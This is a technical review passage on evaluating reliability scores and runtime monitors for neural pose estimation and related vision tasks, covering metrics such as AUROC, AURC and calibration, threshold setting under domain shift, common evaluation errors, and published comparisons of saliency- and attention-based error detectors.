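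They then trained a version of SPNv2 without the keypoint task. Its reconstructed scene lacked the thin antennas and contained traces of the solar panels' texture from the synthetic training images, which suggested overfitting. On laboratory photographs lit by a lamp that imitates the sun, this version had a rotation error of 34.9°, compared with 15.5° for the version trained on both tasks. The reconstructed cues were consistent with how well the two networks generalised, but two networks are too few to establish a relationship.

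Cues that are sufficient to produce a pose may not be the ones the network uses on real images, since there may be other ways to produce the same pose. To save memory, Legrand and colleagues rendered only the satellite's pixels at the chosen pose and set all others to black. The NeRF could therefore place cues only inside the satellite's true outline, and this outline may itself help SPNv2 recover the pose.

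Because the background is black, the method cannot reveal whether a network relies on it. If a network had learned to use the Earth behind the satellite, or a marker board around an ape, the NeRF would have had no pixels in which to reproduce it. The renderings would therefore lack background cues whether or not SPNv2 uses them. Testing for such cues would require letting the NeRF render the whole image, removing the satellite, and checking whether SPNv2 still recovers the pose.

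## How is a filter for pose estimates evaluated?

Evaluating a filter requires held-out images with known poses, which were not used to train the network or design the reliability score. The evaluator chooses a measure of error and the limit above which an estimate counts as a failure. The network then estimates the pose in each image, and the evaluator scores each estimate's reliability without using the true pose. The evaluator then compares the scores with the errors to check how well the scores rank the estimates, how many failures remain after filtering, and whether any probabilities derived from the scores are accurate.

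Take ten estimates, with the on-target share as the reliability score and a failure limit of 5°:

| On-target share | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation error | 30° | 12° | 4.5° | 6° | 4° | 2° | 3° | 1.5° | 178° | 1° |
| Failure | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Four of the ten fail. In the failure with a share of 0.8, the network has the object almost back to front.

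### Ranking

AUROC compares every failure with every accurate prediction. If $F$ is the set of failures, $A$ the set of accurate predictions and $g_i$ the score of prediction $i$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|F|\,|A|}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in A}\Big(\mathbf 1[g_i<g_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[g_i=g_j]\Big)$$

The example's four failures and six accurate predictions form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The failures at 0.2 and 0.3 score below all six accurate predictions, and the failure at 0.5 scores below five of them. The failure at 0.8 scores below one accurate prediction and ties with another, which counts as half. The total is 6 + 6 + 5 + 1.5 = 18.5, so the AUROC is 18.5/24, or 0.77.

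AUROC treats errors of 6° and 178° alike. Spearman's rank correlation needs no failure limit because it correlates the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the errors. A perfect reliability score would give a correlation of −1. The correlation here is −0.60, and it would be −0.98 without the back-to-front estimate. The drawback of Spearman's correlation is that it also depends on whether the score puts errors of 1° and 2° in the right order, which may not matter for a robot.

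AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, focuses on how well the filter finds failures. If a user inspects the estimates from the lowest score upwards, precision is the fraction of inspected estimates that are failures, and recall is the fraction of all failures found so far. AUPRC is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. In the example, the precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/9 as the four failures are found (the last value counts both predictions with a score of 0.8), so the AUPRC is 0.80.

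### Filtering

Rejecting shares below 0.5 removes two failures and one accurate prediction. The filter's coverage is then 70%, and 2 of the 7 remaining estimates are failures, so the failure rate drops from 40% to 29%. The failure rate among the predictions that a filter keeps is its selective risk. For a threshold $\tau$ and $N$ predictions, the coverage $C$ and selective risk $R$ are

$$C(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1[g_i\ge\tau],\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i\ell_i\,\mathbf 1[g_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i\mathbf 1[g_i\ge\tau]}$$

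where $\ell_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the risk for any loss, so $\ell_i$ could also be the error in degrees. That choice can reverse the verdict on a filter. The mean error of the ten estimates is 24.2°, and filtering raises it to 27.9°, because the filter keeps the back-to-front estimate and rejects three with smaller errors. The median error falls from 4.25° to 3°.

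Research on runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it operates, often expresses outcomes as fractions of all images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They report the safety gain (failures rejected), the residual hazard (failures kept) and the availability cost (accurate predictions rejected). In the worked example, these are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The selective risk is the residual hazard divided by the coverage.

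An evaluation should compare such figures with those for random rejection. The runway network failed on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. One monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. It had a safety gain of 0.041 and an availability cost of 0.150, so 21% of the images it rejected were failures, about the same as for random rejection. A monitor that used the network's internal features did better, as 38% of the images it rejected were failures.

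A single threshold gives the selective risk at only one coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots this risk at every coverage, and the area under the curve (AURC) is the average. The example has an AURC of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for a random order and 0.11 for a perfect one. The calculation uses the tie rule from *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which takes the expected risk when tied predictions are ordered randomly.

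AURC depends heavily on a few failures with high scores. If the back-to-front estimate had a share of 0.95 instead of 0.8, the AURC would rise to 0.37, close to that of a random order, while the AUROC would only fall to 0.71. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore average the residual hazard over all coverages instead of the selective risk. If $q$ is the fraction of accurate predictions, their measure is

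$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,q(1-q)+\tfrac12(1-q)^2$$

In the example it is 0.135, and the change from 0.8 to 0.95 raises it only to 0.150. A random order gives 0.20 and a perfect order gives 0.08.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores for image classifiers and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one case they examined closely, the failures with the highest confidence were mostly images with ambiguous or wrong labels. Wrong labels in pose datasets could dominate AURC in the same way.

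Researchers disagree about whether a measure should depend on the accuracy of the underlying network. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) favors measures such as AUROC because a more accurate network can have a lower risk-coverage curve even if its scores are no better at detecting failures. Traub and colleagues object that AUROC ignores how many failures there are to detect. The disagreement matters when a method changes the network itself, but it matters little when comparing several saliency scores on the same predictions, because $q$ is then fixed and the formula above gives the same ranking as AUROC.

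### The failure limit

If the limit in the example is raised from 5° to 10°, the prediction with the 6° error counts as accurate. The failure rate before filtering falls to 30%, and the AUROC falls slightly, to 15.5/21, or 0.74. However, filtering at 0.5 now leaves a failure rate of 1/7, or 14%, which is half the rate with the 5° limit. The network and the scores haven't changed, so neither the AUROC nor the failure rate means much without the limit.

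The limit should come from the task. For example, if a gripper can tolerate an error of 1 cm at the ends of a 20 cm rod, a rotation about the middle may be off by up to about 6°. When several tasks use the same estimates, it is better to report results at several limits.

The limit also affects AUPRC by changing the failure rate, which is about equal to the AUPRC of a random order. Suppose each accurate prediction in the example occurred ten times, giving 4 failures among 64 predictions. The AUROC would still be 0.77, but the AUPRC would drop from 0.80 to 0.58, and the AUPRC of a random order would drop from about 0.40 to 0.06. Comparing the score's two AUPRC values directly would make it look worse at finding failures, although it ranks them just as well.

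The failure detector that Chan tested had similar AUROCs for a drill (0.86) and a duck (0.84), but its AUPRC was 0.57 for the drill and 0.93 for the duck. A random detector's AUPRC equals the share of estimates that are failures, which at the 5° limit was 17% for the drill and 72% for the duck. The detector therefore exceeded the random level by 0.40 for the drill but only 0.21 for the duck.

### Calibration

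A share of 0.7 does not mean that an estimate has a 70% chance of being accurate. Turning scores into probabilities takes a further step, such as fitting a logistic regression to estimates with known errors. Expected calibration error then tests the probabilities. It sorts the predictions into bins $B_b$ by their stated probability of being accurate and compares the average stated probability with the fraction that are accurate:

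$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

The error depends on the choice of bins, especially in a small test. If the ten shares are read as probabilities, the error is 0.01 with two bins split at 0.5, but 0.33 with a separate bin for each distinct score. Small samples also affect selective risk. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting selective risk when a filter keeps fewer than 50 predictions.

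Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. A score that gave all ten estimates a probability of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten are accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold could separate the failures from the accurate estimates.

Target calibration error is a more direct measure for a filter. It is the average gap between the failure rate that a threshold should produce and the rate it produces on test data. If thresholds meant to give failure rates of 5%, 10% and 20% actually give 8%, 12% and 19%, the target calibration error is 2 percentage points. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses this measure for language models.

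Some methods output a region of possible poses instead of a probability of failure. The regions are calibrated if, for example, 90% regions contain the true pose 90% of the time. Checking each coordinate separately is not enough, because if the errors in six coordinates are independent, six 90% intervals all contain the truth only 53% of the time. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) reports that after an aircraft's estimated positions were smoothed over time, each of the three coordinates was calibrated but the position as a whole was not. The paper also measures sharpness, the size of the region, because a region can be calibrated but too large to be useful.

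### Datasets and changes of conditions

| Dataset | What can differ between training and test |
|---|---|
| Linemod | Little, since the backgrounds are similar |
| Linemod-Occluded | Other objects partly hide the target |
| SPEED+ | Synthetic images for training, laboratory photographs for testing |
| LARD | New runways, real footage, added blur, fog or noise |
| Robots with motion capture | Other rooms for training, the laboratory for testing |

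Linemod is suitable for testing whether a score detects ordinary errors, but a network that relies on the dataset's marker boards may rarely fail there. Linemod-Occluded has 1,214 images with labelled poses for eight objects. All the images come from one Linemod scene, so good results on this dataset don't show that a filter works in a new place.

SPEED+ has about 60,000 synthetic images of a spacecraft and 9,531 photographs of a model of it. Of the photographs, 6,740 (lightbox) were taken in diffuse light and 2,791 (sunlamp) under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, notes that the distances to the spacecraft have similar distributions in all three sets, so greater distance can't explain why errors are larger on the photographs. A simple network trained only on synthetic images had a mean rotation error of 18°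 on synthetic images, 67° on lightbox and 88° on sunlamp, while random guessing would give about 126°. Stronger networks also do worse on photographs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Compact and Efficient 6DoF Pose Estimation* (2025), the network that did best on lightbox had a combined pose error of 0.288 there, compared with about 0.024 on synthetic images.

If nearly every estimate fails after such a shift, almost any score has a high AUPRC and there are few good estimates for a filter to keep. The evaluator then needs a better network or a less strict failure limit.

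LARD contains images of runways and gives the aircraft's position and orientation for each image. Dario and colleagues used it to test runway detection, counting an image as a failure if the network missed the runway or drew a poor box around it. Testing pose estimates would also require computing the aircraft's pose from the runway's corners.

The robot dataset of Carlotti and colleagues includes known poses only for the laboratory, so a test of changed conditions has to use the network trained in the other rooms. With the error limits set at 1 metre and 45°, 71% of that network's laboratory estimates failed, compared with 30% for the network trained there. An evaluator can compare filters on both networks using the same images.

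### Setting a threshold

With labelled images from the place where the system will operate, one can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati does this for a classifier of small photographs. The method fixes the candidate thresholds before using any calibration labels, then computes for each one an upper confidence bound on the failure rate among the predictions it accepts. A threshold qualifies if its bound is no higher than the target failure rate.

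If a candidate accepts $m$ calibration predictions and none fails, the upper bound on its failure rate at confidence $1-\delta$ is $1-\delta^{1/m}$. For one candidate at 95% confidence, 59 accepted predictions without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5%. Gogulapati tests 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and divides $\delta$ by 315 so that a bad candidate is unlikely to pass by chance. This raises the requirement from 59 to 171. With only 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no threshold that could be certified for the 5% target.

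This guarantee applies to the average failure rate on future images from the same population as the calibration images. It does not apply to single images or changed conditions.

Without labels, a common threshold is a quantile of the scores in normal operation. Dario and colleagues set the limits of their image-property monitor from the extremes of its training images. For a saliency filter, one could collect on-target shares in the laboratory and reject any estimate whose share is below their 5th percentile. This would reject about 5% of estimates on similar images, but it wouldn't guarantee a low failure rate among the rest. If 30% of estimates are failures and the filter rejects 5% of all estimates, all of them failures, then 25/95, or about 26%, of the accepted estimates are still failures.

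In a new room, the rejection rate can change too. The user could recompute the percentile there without labels, but the filter would then keep 95% of the estimates even if all of them were wrong.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction can fail when the labels come from a different domain. The method computes the error scores of $n$ labelled calibration images and takes the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as a threshold. The region for a new image contains every pose whose error score would not exceed this threshold. It includes the true pose with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the calibration and test images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new image's error score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. In SPEED+, the laboratory photographs are not exchangeable with the synthetic images, because errors on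 the photographs tend to be larger. When Dolgov calibrated regions to contain 90% of rotation errors on synthetic images, they contained only 21% to 38% on the lightbox photographs and 9% to 15% on the sunlamp photographs.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, reduced this problem without labelled photographs. They trained a second network on unlabelled photographs to make synthetic images look realistic without changing the pose, then calibrated on those images. The share of test images where a plausible-looking region excluded the true pose fell from as much as 43.5% to at most 3.3%. The same approach could set a threshold for a saliency score. However, the formal guarantee still does not hold, because the altered images only approximate real ones. The method also needs photographs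 from the new domain in advance.

### Design errors and their controls

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-duplicates in the calibration and test sets. A learned score can then do well by recognising scenes. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same set, and Carlotti and colleagues split their recordings by time. Even a correct split leaves fewer independent tests than frames. In a recording of a landing, Valentin and colleagues used frames at least one second apart to keep the correlation between successive errors below a third of its maximum. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames from one such recording may provide only about 100 independent tests. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole recordings instead of single frames.

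Images without a target can also inflate the results. Of about 5,000 test images that Carlotti and colleagues recorded in the laboratory, only about 1,000 show a robot, and they evaluated poses only on those. Suppose someone had counted the other 4,000 as failures and given them the lowest score because their target mask is empty. With 300 failures and 700 accurate estimates among the remaining images, a score that merely guessed on them would have an AUROC of

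$$\frac{4000\times1+300\times0.5}{4300}=0.97$$

Detecting that the robot is absent from an image is useful, but it needs a separate test. The evaluator may have to remove images without the robot by hand, since some datasets still label them with poses. For example, *MR6D* (2025), a benchmark for mobile robots, includes pose labels for objects outside the camera's view.

Choosing the threshold on the test images makes a filter look better than it is. In the worked example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 after seeing the errors lowers the failure rate from 29% to 17%. Trying several saliency methods, layers and mask margins and reporting only the best result causes the same problem. Gogulapati uses separate images for training the classifier, selecting its final version, building the scores, setting the threshold and testing. Knowledge of the test domain can also leak into the network.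 According to *FastPose-ViT* (2025), some leading teams in a SPEED+ competition tuned their training images with prior knowledge of the hidden test domains.

The hardest problem to notice is that a score may only track distance. Suppose that 10 of 100 estimates fail when the robot is near and 50 of 100 fail when it is far away. A score that is always higher for near robots, but random within each group, has an AUROC of 0.74, almost as high as in the worked example. Comparing failures only with accurate estimates from the same distance band reduces the AUROC to 0.5. The bands must be narrow, or differences in distance within them will still raise the AUROC.

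Target size and blur need the same control, and the score should also be compared with simple filters that use only the mask's area or the image's sharpness. A score that does no better than mask area might still add information to it, which can be tested by fitting one classifier to the area alone and another to both. The classifier with more inputs can do worse, as when Gogulapati added a distance between internal features to two confidence measures and the AUROC on new images fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

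Tests with artificial fog or blur should report results separately for each level of severity. In the heaviest fog, Dario and colleagues' image-property monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network failed on only 29%. Failures were more common in foggy images than in clear ones, so in a test that mixed the two, a score that only detected fog would have an AUROC above 0.5.

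## How well do explanation-based scores find errors in classification, segmentation and driving?

Most tests of whether explanations can reveal errors come from tasks other than pose estimation, and these tasks define errors differently. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so researchers don't have to decide how much error counts as a failure. They do for segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object, because the output can be nearly right, as in pose estimation. In driving, researchers usually count a failure when the car leaves the road, not when a single steering angle is off.

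### Changing the pixels that matter

One way to test a classification without its label is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted class stays the same. But an image has so many pixels that random changes rarely affect the few that decide the class. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses an explanation to choose which pixels to change.

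Let $A_j$ be the contribution of pixel value $x_j$ to the score of the predicted class, computed for example by integrated gradients with a black baseline. The method selects each value with probability

$$P_j=\frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k|A_k/x_k|}$$

and sets the selected values to black. It makes $S$ altered copies in this way and runs the network on each. The confidence is the fraction of copies that keep the original class.

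With integrated gradients and a black baseline, dividing the attribution $A_j$ by the input value $x_j$ gives the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. Jha and colleagues show that this ratio approximates the output's sensitivity to $x_j$ if the linear part of the attribution dominates.

Suppose one of 1,000 pixel values decides the class and has 60% of the total attribution. If each copy of the image changes one value at random, about one copy in 1,000 changes class, so the confidence, which is the share of copies that keep their class, is 0.999. If the value is instead chosen with probability proportional to its attribution, about 60% of copies change class and the confidence is 0.4.

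The method needs no labels, training data or calibration set. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say its confidence represents the probability that a prediction is correct. This claim is too strong, because converting the confidence into a probability would require labelled images, as it does for the on-target share.

Jha and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by up to 50° and found that accuracy and confidence both fell as the angle grew. A score that measured only the rotation would fall in the same way, so this trend does not prove that the confidence can identify the misread digits at a given angle.

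Another test used adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to make a network give a particular wrong answer. When Jha and colleagues masked the 4% of values with the highest attributions in a photograph of a yawl, a small sailing boat, the network still answered "yawl". With a patch that made the network answer "banana", similar masking often restored the answer "yawl". A project poster, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with patches.

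Patches suit the method unusually well because the wrong answer depends on a small group of pixels. If a network confuses two similar dog breeds, the whole animal may support the wrong answer, and most changes to the pixels would then leave that answer the same. The method would also give low confidence to a correct answer that depends only on a bird's beak.

Two details of the algorithm also limit what it can detect. First, the probabilities $P_j$ add up to 1, so a copy made exactly as described differs from the original in only one value on average, which would rarely change the predicted class of a photograph with 150,000 values. The number of changed values is therefore an important setting, and the patch examples change far more than one. Second, the algorithm uses a black baseline, so it barely alters dark objects, a limit it shares with integrated gradients. If a network relied on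 a dark object, its prediction would stay the same and seem reliable.

### Uncertainty in the explanation

One can also compute several explanations of the same prediction, without changing the image, and measure how much they differ. *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) does this with contrastive explanations. If a network predicts "bull mastiff", one map shows what distinguishes a bull mastiff from a boxer, and another what distinguishes it from a border terrier.

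To make such a map, they use Grad-CAM or another gradient method, but replace the score of the predicted class $P$ with the training loss between $P$ and a contrasting class $Q$. They repeat this for every class with a probability above 0.00001. The variance of the maps at each pixel forms an uncertainty map $u$. They then compute two numbers, where $m$ is the ordinary saliency map:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|u\cap m|}{|u\cup m|},\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mu(u)}{\sigma(u)}$$

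The first score measures the overlap of the two maps, counting only pixels above a threshold, usually 0.1. The second is the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation. Both scores should be higher for wrong predictions. A large overlap means that the features marked as important in the explanation are also the ones whose importance is uncertain.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested six networks on 500 random images from ImageNet, using four saliency methods. The average SNR was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations of network and method, and the average overlap was higher in 22. These are some of the results with Grad-CAM:

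| Network | Overlap, correct | Overlap, wrong | SNR, correct | SNR, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.394 | 0.523 | 0.788 | 0.954 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.786 | 1.152 | 1.457 |
| Swin (a transformer) | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.866 | 1.012 |

Both exceptions involved Swin. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, Swin's average overlap was 0.211 for correct predictions and 0.181 for wrong ones. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to the coarse maps, which have only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement. Raising the threshold to 0.4 or more restored the expected order, but a user has to choose the threshold before knowing which predictions are wrong.

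The averages come without their spread, so they don't show how well a filter would work. For VGG-16, the average overlap differs by 0.13 between the two groups. If the values in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.13, the AUROC is 0.76. If the standard deviation is 0.26, the AUROC is only 0.64.

There is also no test of whether VOICE finds errors better than the network's own class probabilities. This matters because VOICE's calculation only includes contrasting classes whose probability is above a cutoff. Fewer classes pass the cutoff when the network is more confident, so the uncertainty map may partly duplicate the network's confidence.

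Saliency-based scores have other competitors besides class probabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues summarise a comparison of confidence measures on German traffic signs. With some measures, more than 80% of all images were classified correctly and accepted, while fewer than 0.1% were misclassified and accepted. The best results came from deep ensembles and from networks trained to output a confidence, neither of which uses saliency.

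One example from VOICE shows a weakness of the on-target share. In an image of a dog and a cat, VGG-16 correctly identified the dog as a bull mastiff, but after a small adversarial change to the pixels, it classified the dog as a boxer. Grad-CAM marked the dog in both cases, so the on-target share would probably have missed the error. The uncertainty map, however, moved from the area around the explanation to the cat's face. In another example, the network correctly classified an image from outside ImageNet, but the overlap was large, so a filter based on overlap might have rejected a correct answer.

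### Learning from labelled errors

VOICE and attribution-based confidence are both based on a guess about how wrong predictions differ from right ones. Labelled images make it possible to learn which saliency maps go with errors instead. *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction* (Kierdorf and Roscher, 2023) does this for a network that predicts from a photograph whether a cauliflower will be ready for harvest within three days. The task is hard because leaves usually cover the head.

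They computed Grad-CAM maps for 196 validation images, compressed each map from 65,536 numbers to 50, and grouped similar maps into eight clusters. They then used the labels to calculate the percentage of wrong predictions in each cluster. A new image joins a cluster according to its five nearest neighbours among the validation maps and gets that cluster's percentage as its score. (Kierdorf and Roscher call this a reliability score, although a higher value means a less reliable prediction.)

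About 95% of the validation predictions in one cluster were wrong, and that cluster contained over 70% of all the errors. The next worst cluster had an error rate of 30%, or six images. Kierdorf and Roscher therefore reversed every prediction in the bad cluster. This raised accuracy on 194 test images from 72.41% to 88.14%.

Reversing predictions works only with two classes. In pose estimation, for example, knowing that a pose is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of how well the clusters would work as a filter. The network made about 53 errors on the test images, and 80% of them, or about 43, were in the bad cluster. Reversing the predictions in that cluster corrected those 43 but produced a net gain of only about 31, so it must have made about 12 correct answers wrong. Rejecting the whole cluster would have discarded about 55 images and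 lowered the failure rate among the rest from 28% to about 8%. The counts are approximate, partly because the reported accuracy of 72.41% does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 194.

To be wrong on 95% of the images in the bad cluster, the network must have information that separates the two classes and use it the wrong way round. A network that found nothing useful should be right about half the time. The result therefore seems inconsistent with Kierdorf and Roscher's suggestion that the network found no distinctive features in these images.

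Another possible explanation is that the labels influenced the maps. The paper says that Grad-CAM explains "the class of interest", but not whether this was the predicted class or the true one. If it was the true class, wrong predictions would tend to have nearly blank maps, because Grad-CAM's ReLU removes evidence against the class it explains. These maps would form a cluster containing both kinds of error, as in the study, but nobody could compute them for an unlabelled plant. Repeating the experiment with maps of the predicted class would show whether this explanation is correct.

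The result also depended on the saliency method. Kierdorf and Roscher tried occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when a patch covers part of the image. Every cluster of these maps had an error rate between 10% and 30%, so reversing a cluster's predictions would have made the classifier worse. They rejected LIME after looking at its maps.

Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, also learn from labelled errors, but their explanation tests how much of the image the network needs. They compare segmentations using the Dice score, which for two sets of pixels $A$ and $B$ is

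$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Dice score is 1 when two sets are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. MiSuRe first blacks out everything except the object that the network has marked, then runs the network again. If the Dice score between the new and original segmentations is 0.9 or lower, MiSuRe enlarges the visible region and repeats the test until the score exceeds 0.9. An optimiser then removes as much of the region as it can while preserving the segmentation, which leaves the minimally sufficient region.

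This process provides three features without using the true outline:

- the number of enlargements
- the Dice score between the original segmentation and the one made from the minimally sufficient region
- the size of that region divided by the size of the marked object

Hasany and colleagues turned them into a reliability score by fitting a logistic regression for each of eight organs in CT scans. Each regression predicts whether the segmentation's Dice score against the true outline is above 0.9, so fitting it requires labels.

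The AUROC was 0.98 for the left kidney, 0.97 for the right kidney, 0.95 for the gallbladder, 0.94 for the liver, 0.88 for the spleen and the stomach, 0.78 for the aorta and 0.72 for the pancreas. The pancreas had the lowest AUROC but the highest accuracy, at 98%. This suggests that nearly all pancreas segmentations were on the same side of the limit, so always giving the more common answer would have been right almost every time.

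The size of the organ may explain part of the success. Small objects needed more enlargements and a relatively larger region, so two of the three features carry information about size. Size also affects the Dice score directly. Suppose the network marks a disc whose radius is one pixel too small. If the true radius is 10 pixels, the Dice score is 0.895 and the segmentation fails. If the true radius is 50 pixels, the score is 0.980. A score based only on the size of the marked area might therefore do well, just as mask area might for pose estimates.

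Hasany and colleagues do not compare their score with size or any other signal. The obvious baseline is the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class at each pixel. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses this probability to detect errors, having found no significant difference between it and entropy. The network produces this probability along with the segmentation, whereas MiSuRe takes three to four seconds per image. Hasany and colleagues also do not describe a separate test set for the regression. The validation data came from only 12 scans, and neighbouring slices of a scan look alike, so performance on new patients could be worse.

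### Unusual maps while driving

ThirdEye scores how unusual a self-driving car's saliency maps are and raises an alarm when the score is much higher than in normal driving. It needs no examples of failure. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared it with methods that measure the driving network's uncertainty. Tonella and Stocco had helped create ThirdEye, so they had no obvious reason to bias the comparison against it.

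The test used the Udacity driving simulator, where ThirdEye was developed, and DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images. It included 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some happened in extreme conditions such as night, snow or thick fog, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine with deliberately faulty versions of the network.

The comparison used ThirdEye's best configuration, which scores the change between successive maps, and three other methods. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving and uses its reconstruction error, so it does not use the driving network. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the steering angle varies. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and measures how much their steering angles differ.

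For each method, Grewal and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and set a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. They then checked for alarms in one-second windows, up to three seconds before each failure. The $F_3$ score combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of these alarms, with more weight on recall:

$$F_3=\frac{10\,PR}{9P+R}$$

The table gives averages over the three windows, in percent:

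| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_3$, extreme weather | $F_3$, milder weather | $F_3$, faulty networks | $F_3$, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

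ThirdEye detected most failures, and its recall was only 4 to 6 points below that of the uncertainty methods. Its main weakness was false alarms, which made up about three quarters of its warnings. Failures are much rarer on a real road than in this test, so the proportion of false alarms would be higher there.

The comparison with SelfOracle is more favourable to saliency. SelfOracle did better when the weather changed, which is easy to see in the image. ThirdEye did much better when the network was faulty and the weather was normal. We would expect this if saliency maps contain information about the network that the image alone does not.

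But even on the faulty networks, the ensembles did better than ThirdEye. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles, kept only those that drove reliably, and applied them to recorded images. The ensembles therefore could not measure the uncertainty of the faulty network that was driving. They probably did better because they responded to the unusual views that the camera records as a car drifts towards the edge of the track.

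Grewal and colleagues also report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, an ensemble of 50 took 17.7, and Monte Carlo dropout with 32 runs took 13.6. These times come from a processor that ran the ensemble's networks in parallel, without a graphics card. Some other saliency scores could be faster, because an input gradient for a single steering angle takes little computation.

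Earlier evaluations used fixed windows of 15 frames, but in the re-test Grewal and colleagues adjusted the windows to each recording's frame rate, which changed the results for ThirdEye and SelfOracle. They also report each method at the threshold setting that worked best for it in the test. This makes all the scores somewhat optimistic, but it probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 66 and 90.

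### Attention in vision-language models

The saliency scores based on shape assume that a concentrated map goes with a good prediction. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption about attention in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which answer questions about images. They averaged the attention from the answer's words to each image patch, then computed the entropy of the resulting map and counted its separate bright regions.

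Neither entropy nor the number of extra regions predicted whether the answer was right. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and both confidence intervals included zero. A classifier trained with correctness labels on 11 features of the attention maps was right only 52% to 55% of the time.

Mann and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness that entropy and the number of regions do not capture.

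They compared attention with other signals on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the internal state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

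The probe is a classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state at one layer. It needs labelled answers for training, and the choice of layer matters a lot. A linear probe on LLaVA's final layer reached only 0.620. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the answer's probability did better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.795. POPE is therefore a difficult test for simple signals in general, not just for attention.

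Examples help explain why the shape of the map was uninformative. When PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, its attention was concentrated on the dog, but it wrongly answered "no". Attention was similarly sharp and in the right place in about 15% of the LLaVA errors that Mann and colleagues examined. About 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention. Most of these were answers to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, for which attention to the whole image is reasonable.

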